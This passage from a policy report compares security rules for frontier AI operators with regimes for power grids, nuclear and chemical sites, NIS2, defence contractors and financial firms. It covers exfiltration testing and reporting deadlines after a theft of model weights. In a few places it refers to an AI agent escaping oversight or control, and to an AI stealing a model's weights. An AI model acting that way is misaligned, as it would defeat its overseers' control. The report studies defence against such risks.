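These findings are mainly about whether companies followed the rules. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime protects best because too little public data exists on companies' actual security. They also spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some officials were reluctant to take part while a new administration was settling in. The study ends with four possible models for governing AI security, from binding government standards to self-regulation.

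### The electricity grid

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The industry then set up NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which ran voluntary standards for decades. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and NERC asked for stronger legal powers. Congress granted these in 2005, after a larger blackout in 2003. NERC still drafts the standards, but they are now binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

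Under the security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), a company sorts its computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how much their failure could disrupt the grid. The control centres for the largest areas are high-impact, and the systems of a power station that generates 1,500 megawatts or more are generally medium-impact. The standards prescribe detailed duties for these two tiers. For example, the company must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. Low-impact systems have a much shorter list of duties.

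NERC's regional bodies audit the companies that operate the grid about every three years, and most others about every six. The law originally set the maximum fine at $1 million a day for each violation, and the limit rises with inflation. In 2019 NERC settled 127 violations by one company for $10 million, or about $79,000 each, and withheld the company's name. Companies can therefore commit many violations despite binding rules and regular audits, and their customers may not learn of them.

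The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported in 2019 that the CIP standards didn't fully cover the leading guidance on cybersecurity. Mitch and colleagues take this as a sign that rules written by an industry may be less strict. The GAO also criticised the 1,500-megawatt threshold because it didn't account for coordinated attacks. Losing five 1,400-megawatt stations together would remove 7,000 megawatts, but each station is below the threshold. Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness. A company with five models trained on 9 x 10^25 FLOP each is below the American thresholds, even if one intruder could steal all five.

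### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every US nuclear power plant and defines the "design basis threat", the attacks a plant must be able to defeat. These include attacks by well-trained armed groups, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the details are secret. A plant doesn't have to be designed to withstand an attack by an enemy state. Since 2009, operators have also had to protect the computers that matter for safety, security and emergency response against cyberattacks within the defined threat. The NRC approves each operator's cybersecurity plan.

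The NRC stages a "force-on-force" exercise at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team with simulated weapons attacks the plant and tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. In an earlier programme, which ran from 1991 to 2001, testers found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants, even though those plants knew when the attack was coming. The plants also had approved security plans, so reading the plans would not have revealed the weaknesses. Plants still receive some notice, for safety reasons, so the exercises measure how guards perform when they expect an attack.

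Between exercises, the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant. Operators report performance indicators and security events, and the NRC sends more inspectors to plants where such events are repeated or serious. It publishes its enforcement actions and can suspend or revoke the licence a plant needs to operate.

Nuclear safety also relies on "defence in depth", a principle that Ee and colleagues recommended for AI in 2023. An operator installs several layers of protection and doesn't depend on any single one. RAND's higher security levels apply the same idea. For the details, Ee and colleagues preferred to borrow from cybersecurity, which they considered an especially rich source for AI developers.

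### Chemical facilities

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) started in 2007 and applied to sites that held large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals. A site reported its holdings to the Department of Homeland Security, which decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. A high-risk site then wrote a plan for meeting 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and the department reviewed the plan and inspected the site.

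Because the standards were outcome-based, a site could choose measures that suited it. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that contains high-risk chemicals. A required perimeter fence would enclose much of an open campus, while locks and access checks on the building would protect the chemicals better.

In 2013 the GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 individual plans. The department changed its procedures and finished sooner, but even a delay a tenth as long would outlast the time an AI model stays among the most capable. In 2020 the GAO reported that the department hadn't reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for the programme in more than ten years. Some sites found that the guidance no longer applied to them.

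Congress authorised CFATS only for limited periods and let the authority expire on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had taken over the programme, could then no longer enforce the standards or require inspections at the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites it covered. Congress had still not renewed the authority when Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, which is useful when technology changes quickly, but drafters of AI rules can get the same benefit by requiring a review every few years and keeping the duties in force until new ones replace them.

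### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, adopted in 2022, covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in yearly turnover, and divides them into "essential" and "important" entities. Both groups must take measures proportionate to their risks in ten areas, such as incident handling, supply-chain security and access control. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures.

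An entity must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time but normally investigate important ones only after signs that they have broken the rules. Member states must allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case.

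NIS2 is a directive, so it only takes full effect once each country has written it into national law. The deadline was 17 October 2024. In November 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it of complete legislation, and 19 still hadn't done so by May 2025. National versions also differ and keep changing. Hungary narrowed the scope and requirements of its version in January 2026, according to *Resilience / Cybersecurity*, a collection of updates from the law firm CMS. It is too early to tell whether NIS2 has reduced successful attacks. The AI Act avoids the delay in national adoption because it is a regulation and applies directly in every member state.

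### Defence contractors and self-certification

The US Department of Defense requires contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information on their own systems, mainly by following 110 requirements from NIST. It initially let them certify their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they didn't consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication or handled known vulnerabilities poorly. US health regulators likewise relied on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves, then found widespread noncompliance when they began auditing a sample.

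The department's replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, has three levels. Contractors at the first level, who handle the least sensitive information, still assess themselves. Many at the second level need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors check those at the third. A contractor can't win a contract without the required certificate.

Outside assessment is expensive for small companies. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the defence rules as a barrier, and some avoid defence work because of them. The largest AI operators can afford assessment, so the expense is a weak objection to assessing them, but it is a good reason not to impose the same procedure on a university laboratory.

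### How the AI requirements compare

The table sets the AI rules beside the older regimes, using the four elements from RAND's study.

| Regime | Authority | Security requirements | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Industry body drafts, federal regulator approves | Prescriptive, in three tiers | Audits about every three or six years | Fines and correction plans |
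| Nuclear plants | Federal regulator licenses each plant | Defeat an attacker the regulator defines | Inspectors on site, mock attacks | Fines, orders, loss of licence |
| Chemical sites, until 2023 | Federal agency, under a temporary law | 18 outcomes, in four tiers | Government review of plans, inspections | Fines and orders to stop operating |
| NIS2 | National authorities | Measures in ten areas, in proportion to risk | Inspections, mostly of essential entities | Fines and binding orders |
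| Defence contractors | Government, by contract | Prescriptive, in three levels | Self-assessment, outside or government assessors | Loss of contracts |
| AI: EU Act and Code | AI Office | Operator names the attackers, Code lists measures | Reports, outside tests of models; outside security review often optional | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| AI: California | Attorney general | Operator's own framework | Published documents and incident reports | Fines |

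California lets AI companies decide how strict their security should be, as grid companies did between 1965 and 2005. Unlike the grid companies, however, AI companies can be fined for breaking their own published promises. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, but it needs enough specialists to use them. US health regulators show the risk of understaffing. According to Mitch and colleagues, their investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply.

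The largest difference in the requirements is who decides which attackers an operator must plan for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides this for nuclear plants, whereas the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves the decision to the operator. The AI Office therefore has to argue case by case with any company that plans only for weak attackers.

AI rules fall furthest behind those for critical infrastructure on verification, because the Code often leaves outside security checks optional. The defence and health audits suggest that without such checks, at least some operators would claim more protection than they have. Illinois's audits will only partly close this gap.

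Fines under AI rules are comparable with those in older regimes, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is higher than NIS2's. But regulators in the older regimes seldom punish a first failure. Mitch and colleagues found that these regulators usually agree a plan with deadlines for correcting the problem and save penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. AI rules could work the same way, provided that the operator restricts the model while a dangerous weakness remains.

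### What carries over

Tiers suit AI well because they reserve the most expensive measures for the most dangerous models. A regulator should assign the tier, or at least be able to overrule the operator, as the Department of Homeland Security could for chemical sites. The tiers should also account for everything an attacker could reach at once, to avoid the problem with the power grid's 1,500-megawatt threshold.

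A regulator could also define the attacker that operators in each tier must defend against. It could start from RAND's operational capacity categories and keep sensitive details secret, as the NRC does. Every operator in a tier would then face the same requirement, which would remove some of the commercial pressure to choose a weak one. The NRC's exclusion of enemy states is harder to copy. The army and the police can help defend a power station, but foreign intelligence agencies threaten an AI company's networks every day, and no government force defends those networks. A regulator that excluded state attackers from the AI definition would have to specify who else would defend against them.

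Of the security practices used for critical infrastructure, mock attacks apply most directly to AI. In an AI version of a force-on-force exercise, a skilled team would have several weeks to run the kind of exfiltration test that NIST's catalogue already describes. Government testers could do this without access to any commercial secrets beyond those they find during the test. Mitch and colleagues point out that NSA and CISA already offer free testing to defence contractors.

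### What does not carry over

An inspector who takes stock can discover that chemicals have been stolen, but not that a model's weights have, because the thief copies the weights and every file in the operator's registry is still there. Police may recover stolen chemicals, whereas copied weights can leave within hours and nobody can reliably retrieve them. The NRC can make a nuclear plant safer by ordering it to shut down, but an order to an AI operator has no effect on a stolen copy. AI rules therefore have to put more weight on preventing theft and detecting it within minutes than on correcting the operator's behaviour afterwards.

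AI also changes faster than these regimes can update their rules. Power stations and chemical plants operate for decades with much the same equipment, so a standard that takes three years to write is still useful. An AI operator may replace its leading model, its chips and its training methods in that time. The law can therefore set the security goal and the attacker that operators must defend against, and leave the measures to guidance that a regulator must review every year. CFATS went ten years without an update, which suggests that a regulator may not keep its guidance current unless the law sets a deadline.

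Having few operators mostly makes oversight easier. US health data rules cover more than a million health care providers, insurers and related bodies, so 60 investigators meant one for roughly every 17,000. With ten AI operators, the same 60 investigators would provide six for each. Mitch and colleagues also expect that a small industry would allow more direct and tailored oversight. But with few operators there are few incidents to learn from, and most of the people who understand the technology work for the companies being inspected. A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a company that supplies a third of the market.

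Finally, the harm from a chemical or nuclear accident is worst near the site. More than 89 million people in the US live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. Authorities can rank these sites by how many people are nearby and plan whom to evacuate. But someone could use an AI model stolen in California to attack a hospital in Poland, so regulators can't rank AI operators by who lives nearby, and the country with the power to inspect may not be the one harmed. Countries without a large operator must depend on other governments' inspections or make access to their market conditional on security.

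### Where large AI models already fall under infrastructure law

None of the regimes above treats training a large AI model as critical infrastructure. A company that trains one can still be covered because of its other activities.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud services, data centres and managed IT services, among other sectors. An operator that runs its own data centres for customers, or sells access to its model over the internet, could fall into one of these categories. Its duties would then concern the security of that service, but the directive has no measures specifically for model weights or capabilities. NIS2 may also affect an operator through its customers. For example, a hospital group that uses an AI agent must manage the risks from its suppliers, so it will probably write security and incident-reporting duties into the contract.

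Agents make the question harder because the same agent can do different jobs. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists NIS2 among several overlapping laws that may bind companies that provide or use agents, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An agent that summarises a grid company's emails may use the same model as one that can switch off the company's equipment, but the second requires far more attention under infrastructure law.

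In the US, an AI company with a defence contract has to protect the government information it holds, but not necessarily the systems on which it trains its models. Federal agencies can also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that this lets the companies serve government clients without applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments. A spy could steal or corrupt a model in those environments, which the cloud service's approval doesn't cover.

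### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's current rules date from 2018 and cover certain digital service providers and operators of essential services such as water, energy, transport and health care. On 12 November 2025, the government introduced a bill to reform them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). BCS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), a presentation from the professional body for computing, lists data centres and large load controllers, which manage electricity use, among the bill's additions. The bill would also cover managed IT providers and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

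The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers add sectors and requirements through secondary legislation. It would also let them direct organisations to take specific steps during a major incident, such as temporarily isolating a network (Gowling WLG, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). A future government could perhaps use the first power to extend the rules to AI operators without a new act.

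The bill was not about AI models when it was introduced. After the incidents of summer 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments on 12 October to help protect organisations from loss-of-control risks, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The amendments were to cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, and reviewing serious AI incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plan contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. It warned that reporting duties might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

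The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller runs AI agents at a security company and wants stricter rules, so he has some reason to emphasise the gaps.

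On Miller's reading, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify if it hit a British hospital. An attack by a criminal who fully controls a stolen model probably wouldn't, since nobody has lost control of the agent in the ordinary sense. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When MPs debated the clause in late November, the minister couldn't immediately give an example of what it would cover and said he might have to write to the MP who had asked.

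Members of the House of Lords proposed going further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and that Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government was resisting the single regulator. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming. Even if it passes with the AI clause, it won't set a security baseline for model weights or require operators to assess a model before release. Ministers would have to add those duties later, and the secondary legislation must first settle whether an AI company or its victim makes the report.

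## Comparison with security rules for financial institutions

Banks and insurers, like AI companies, hold assets that a thief can copy, and their supervisors also have to judge security largely from documents the companies write themselves. Financial rules address this reliance mainly by holding specific people responsible for the documents. Some rules also cover banks' technology suppliers, which may include AI operators.

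### New York's Part 500

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, Part 500, dates from 2017. The state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) enforces it against the banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other businesses it licenses. From January 2027, the department will also house the office that receives AI operators' incident reports.

Each company must assess its cybersecurity risks at least once a year, and again whenever a change in its business or technology materially alters them. NYDFS's training slides, *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), define these risks to include harm to customers, other organisations and critical infrastructure. The company then bases its security programme on the assessment. Most companies must also take certain measures regardless of the result, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and a yearly penetration test.

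A chief information security officer (CISO) runs the programme and reports to the board in writing, with plans for fixing any material weaknesses. By 15 April each year, the CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive sign a statement about the previous calendar year. They certify that the company materially complied with Part 500 or, if it didn't, acknowledge this, name the sections it breached and give a timetable for fixing the problems. Before the regulation's 2023 amendment, companies had no way to acknowledge noncompliance, so a company that knew of a gap could only file a false certificate or none at all. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* calls this a "bedeviling catch-22".

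The signature makes enforcement easier because the department has to prove only that the company missed a requirement and that its executives certified otherwise. California's AI law doesn't require an executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

The largest firms, called Class A companies, are those with at least $20 million in yearly revenue and, counting affiliates that share their systems, either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. They must also monitor accounts with special privileges, collect their security logs centrally and have their cybersecurity programmes independently audited. Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) explains that the auditors may be the company's own staff, provided the company can't influence their decisions, and that the company's risk assessment determines how often they audit. A company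 that underestimates its risks can therefore justify less frequent audits.

Part 500 doesn't describe an adequate risk assessment, so NYDFS has done so through guidance. Its letter of 10 September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments*, covers faults its examiners keep finding, including outdated inventories, failure to separate the original risk from the residual risk, and controls with no visible connection to the assessment. The department expects a company to document which control addresses each risk and why it accepted any risk that remains. It also says that significant developments, such as frontier AI models, may be a reason to update an assessment early.

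The NYDFS letter creates no new obligations, but WilmerHale expects examiners to use the letter as their standard (*NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments*, 2026). It was the department's seventh cybersecurity letter since January, about one every five weeks. The EU's AI Office could issue similar letters to explain what makes an operator's Security Goal too weak, without waiting for a revision of the Code.

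### What New York has penalised

On 5 August 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) announced a $250,000 settlement with a money transfer company. Ransomware had encrypted just over half of the company's servers in September 2022. National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter* reports that the company disclosed the attack to the department on time, and that the department then examined the company's yearly risk assessment. The assessment covered general operational and IT risks but not the cyber threats specific to the company or whether its controls worked. NYDFS treated the inadequate assessment as one violation and the security programme based on it as another. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026) describes a third, which concerned patching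 policies that covered only a few of the third-party software products the company used. The company's small size and cooperation kept the penalty down.

Healthplex, a dental-benefits company, agreed in 2025 to pay $2 million in a settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). An attacker had used a phishing email to get into an employee's mailbox, which held more than 100,000 messages with sensitive personal and health information. According to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*, the company had moved to a new email system without requiring multi-factor authentication for web access, and had no policy for deleting old messages. It learned of the attack in November 2021 but didn't tell NYDFS until April 2022, although it was required to do so within 72 hours. NYDFS also alleged that the company's certifications of compliance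 for several years up to 2021 were improper. Healthplex also agreed to strengthen its controls with the help of an independent auditor (Willkie, 2025).

Other penalties have been larger. Eight car insurers paid a combined $19 million after attackers extracted driver's licence numbers through online quotation forms, according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*. That averages about $2.4 million each, more than double the maximum for a first violation of New York's AI law. In November 2026, Rocket Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million over a breach at Mr. Cooper, a lender it had bought the year before (LaMantia, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*). The allegations again included slow reporting (Appel, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*).

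These cases show that a regulator can penalise a bad risk assessment as well as the breach that follows. But the money transmitter settled almost four years after the attack, and Healthplex more than three and a half years after its own. By then, an AI operator would probably have replaced the model several times, so AI regulators also need quicker remedies, such as an order to restrict a model while they investigate.

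### DORA and the suppliers it reaches

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, crypto-asset companies and most other financial businesses. It makes the board ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Each firm must identify the systems its important functions depend on, protect and monitor them, and keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers.

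A financial firm sends a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The EU's AI Code allows at least two days for the first report.

Supervisors select the firms whose failure would matter most, and these firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Outside specialists study which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they operate. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while most of its defenders don't know about the test. The supervisor approves the scope beforehand and later receives the findings and the firm's plan to fix the problems. Large banks under the European Central Bank's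 direct supervision must use outside testers for every test, and other firms must use them for at least every third test.

This is close to the test that RAND recommends for SL3, and much more specific than anything in the AI Code. An AI operator may have to take part in such a test if a bank relies on its model for an important function, because the bank can bring the operator's systems into scope. However, the testers would be looking for a route to the bank's services and might never try to copy the model's weights.

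DORA also gives EU supervisors direct oversight of suppliers that many financial firms depend on. To choose these suppliers, the supervisors collected the firms' registers of contracts, assessed how important and how replaceable each supplier was, and let the likely candidates respond (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). They published the first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It includes cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of specialised financial software (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)). Each supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three EU supervisory authorities (RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). Such oversight seems necessary, since third parties caused about a third of the technology failures in the authorities' first annual report (Walker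 (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI. On 2 December 2026, the official who directs the joint oversight said AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future, and an Irish central banker expected one on the list "sooner rather than later", according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Designation would let supervisors inspect an AI operator's security, but only to keep its services to financial firms running safely. That purpose does not cover other risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, which could happen without any interruption to the banks it serves.

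A lead overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a supplier with €50 billion in yearly turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day, or €250 million over six months. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion. The overseer can't fine a supplier merely for rejecting a security recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent and no objection from the host country. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives the EU over American cloud companies. An EU overseer of American AI companies would have the same difficulty.

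### PCI DSS, a baseline run by an industry

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. Five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that maintains it. The standard has twelve main requirements, divided into several hundred detailed ones. Card networks and banks enforce it mainly through contracts. A shop that doesn't comply can face fees from its bank or, in the worst case, lose the ability to accept cards.

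The largest merchants, generally those with more than six million transactions a year on one network, need a yearly assessment by a qualified assessor. Smaller merchants mostly complete a questionnaire. Since version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022, a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The company must analyse the risk of doing so, and an assessor must design a test for the substitute. Companies that assess themselves can't use this option. The AI Code also allows substitutes, but the operator justifies them itself.

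Passing an assessment doesn't make a company secure, because assessors check its systems only on particular days and attackers can strike at any time. The US retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

Card networks have good reasons to enforce their standard, because fraud costs their members money and makes customers trust cards less. They can also exclude a careless company from the network. Cloud providers come closest to this position in AI, since most operators need their chips, but the largest providers develop AI models themselves or invest in companies that do. Most of the harm from a stolen or misused model would also fall on third parties. An AI industry standard could work for common measures such as access control, where every operator benefits if the others are secure, but the companies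 would have much less reason to enforce expensive protections against attacks by states.

### Examiners with standing access

Bank supervisors can examine a bank without waiting for an incident or a scheduled audit. US law lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Most banks have a full examination every 12 to 18 months, while the largest have dedicated teams that monitor them all year, traditionally with some examiners working on site. The teams read internal reports, attend meetings with risk staff and compare banks. When they find a weakness, they usually tell the bank in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it.

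Examiners stationed inside a bank are better placed to discover whether a risk officer has any influence than examiners who review an organisation chart once a year. Some proposals would put examiners into AI companies for the same reason. But access achieves little if nobody acts on what the examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to correct them.

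Examiners also become targets for attackers. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. An examiner at an AI operator would know where the model's weights were stored and which defences had failed testing. A regulator would therefore need to protect its own systems nearly as well as the operator protects its weights, or require examiners to keep their notes on the operator's premises.

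### How banks manage the risk of their own models

In banking, a "model" is usually a statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks have developed a discipline called model risk management to catch errors in these estimates. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this discipline. The new text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

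A bank starts with an inventory of the models it is developing or using. People independent enough to be objective validate each important model, generally before the bank first uses it. They examine the model's assumptions, data and design, and compare its estimates with what happened. The bank then keeps monitoring the model, because customers and markets change. If it urgently needs a model that nobody has validated, it should limit the model's use or watch it more closely. It should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Finally, it should look at its models together, since several may share a faulty assumption.

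The regulators call the critical review of a model "effective challenge". Reviewers need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the company to get changes made. This would be a useful addition to the AI Code, which doesn't expressly give the risk officer a veto.

The guidance announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank can't use it as a ready-made procedure for a large AI model. It is also unenforceable, so regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The bulletin says the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

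Even without that exclusion, the method would be hard to apply to catastrophic harm, because it depends on comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose a credit model predicts that 2% of 100,000 borrowers, or 2,000 people, will default this year. If 2,500 default, the difference is about eleven times the usual random variation, assuming that borrowers default independently. The bank knows within a year that the model is wrong or the economy has changed. The hypothetical operator in the hospital example expected its model to cause 0.087 additional successful attacks a year. It would need about 34 years without an additional attack to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than it expected.

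The two kinds of assessment also cover different losses. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank holds capital to absorb its losses. An AI operator has no equivalent reserve for an epidemic. Attackers also search for the most dangerous thing an AI model can do, so its average behaviour is a poor guide to the risk. Model risk management is more useful for an operator's safeguards, which produce many measurable outcomes. The operator can send its filters dangerous test requests every week, count how many they catch, and investigate when the rate falls.

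### Reporting deadlines after a theft of weights

Suppose a Californian operator that has signed the EU's Code discovers at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. A French bank with a licensed New York branch uses the model to check payments for fraud, and the intruder has also taken files on the bank's customers. The operator tells the bank at 15:00, the end of the six hours their contract allows. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the bank decides that the incident is major under DORA and reportable under Part 500. The table ignores time zones and takes the AI deadlines from the Code and the state laws.

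| Deadline | From | To | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 15:00 | Operator | Bank | Contract, six hours | Depends on the contract |
| Tuesday 2 March, 14:00 | Bank | EU financial supervisor | DORA, four hours after classification | A major incident for the bank |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Operator | New York's AI office | New York AI law, 72 hours | The theft has led to death or injury |
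| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | Bank | NYDFS | Part 500, 72 hours after the bank's decision | The bank must notify another authority, or material harm to its operations is likely |
| Friday 5 March, 14:00 | Bank | EU financial supervisor | DORA, 72 hours after the first notification | As on Tuesday |
| Saturday 6 March | Operator | EU AI Office | AI Code, five days | Theft of the weights is enough |
| Tuesday 16 March | Operator | California's Office of Emergency Services | California AI law, 15 days | The theft has led to death or injury |
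| Monday 5 April | Bank | EU financial supervisor | DORA, one month after the intermediate report | As on Tuesday |

If the intruder took only the weights, most of these reports would not be required. The bank's data would be safe and its service would continue, so the bank would probably have nothing to report. Neither state would require a report until someone had been hurt. The only report clearly due to any authority would be the one to the AI Office, on Saturday. A supervisor would therefore learn about the theft of customer files four days sooner than the theft of a model that might help someone attack thousands of companies.

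A bank might have to report the theft of a model's weights alone if it made fraud easier. A thief with a copy of the model could test fraudulent payments on it until one passed, then try the same payment on the bank. The operator should therefore tell the bank which version of the model the thief has, even if no customer data is missing.

The bank's duty to notify its EU supervisor under DORA is enough to require a report in New York, because Part 500 covers incidents that a company must report to another supervisory body, including incidents at its suppliers. The bank depends on the operator for most of the facts in both reports. The operator should keep a single record of what the intruder reached and when, because regulators may later compare the operator's reports with the bank's. The AI Office could be the last EU authority to hear of the theft, because DORA predates it and doesn't name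 it among the bodies with which supervisors share incident reports.

### AI, infrastructure and finance side by side

Financial rules are stricter than AI rules about who signs and how soon a company reports, but they are mostly designed for weaker attackers. NYDFS tells companies that they can protect themselves from more than 90% of the threats they face daily, because most criminals use the same well-known techniques. An intelligence agency that wants a leading model's weights is among the remaining threats. An operator that already meets Part 500 has many of the ordinary controls it needs, but would still have to add protection for the weights and assess how the model could harm other people.

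| | AI | Infrastructure | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute in the EU; compute and revenue in the American states | Size of the organisation, or the damage its failure could do | A financial licence; card data for PCI DSS; importance to financial firms for DORA's suppliers |
| Baseline | The operator chooses the attackers; the EU Code lists measures, California leaves them to the operator | Detailed measures for important grid systems; nuclear plants must defeat an attacker the regulator defines | Fixed minimum measures, plus whatever the company's risk assessment calls for |
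| Assessment | Serious harm the model could do to the public | Mainly harm from an attack on the site or service | Mainly harm to the company's systems, customers and services |
| Test | Outside tests of models under the EU Code; outside security tests often optional | Mock attacks at nuclear plants; audits of grid companies | Yearly penetration tests under Part 500; live simulated attacks on selected firms under DORA |
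| First incident report | 2 to 15 days in the EU, 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | 24 hours under NIS2 | 4 hours after classification under DORA, 72 hours under Part 500 |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU; up to $1 million for a first violation in the American states | Fines; loss of licence for nuclear plants | New York settlements from $250,000 to several million dollars; daily fines for DORA's critical suppliers; loss of card payments |

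## How the requirements have been applied

By early December 2026, the European Commission had been enforcing the AI Act against operators for four months, mainly by asking them questions. Its powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August, allow the AI Office to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

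### The EU's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August, but accounts differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date is almost certainly wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler is also well placed to know, since he represents model providers and saw the process first-hand.

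Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The questions covered cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions partly make up for the Code's lack of a firm requirement for outside security reviews, but the answers are the operators' own descriptions of their security.

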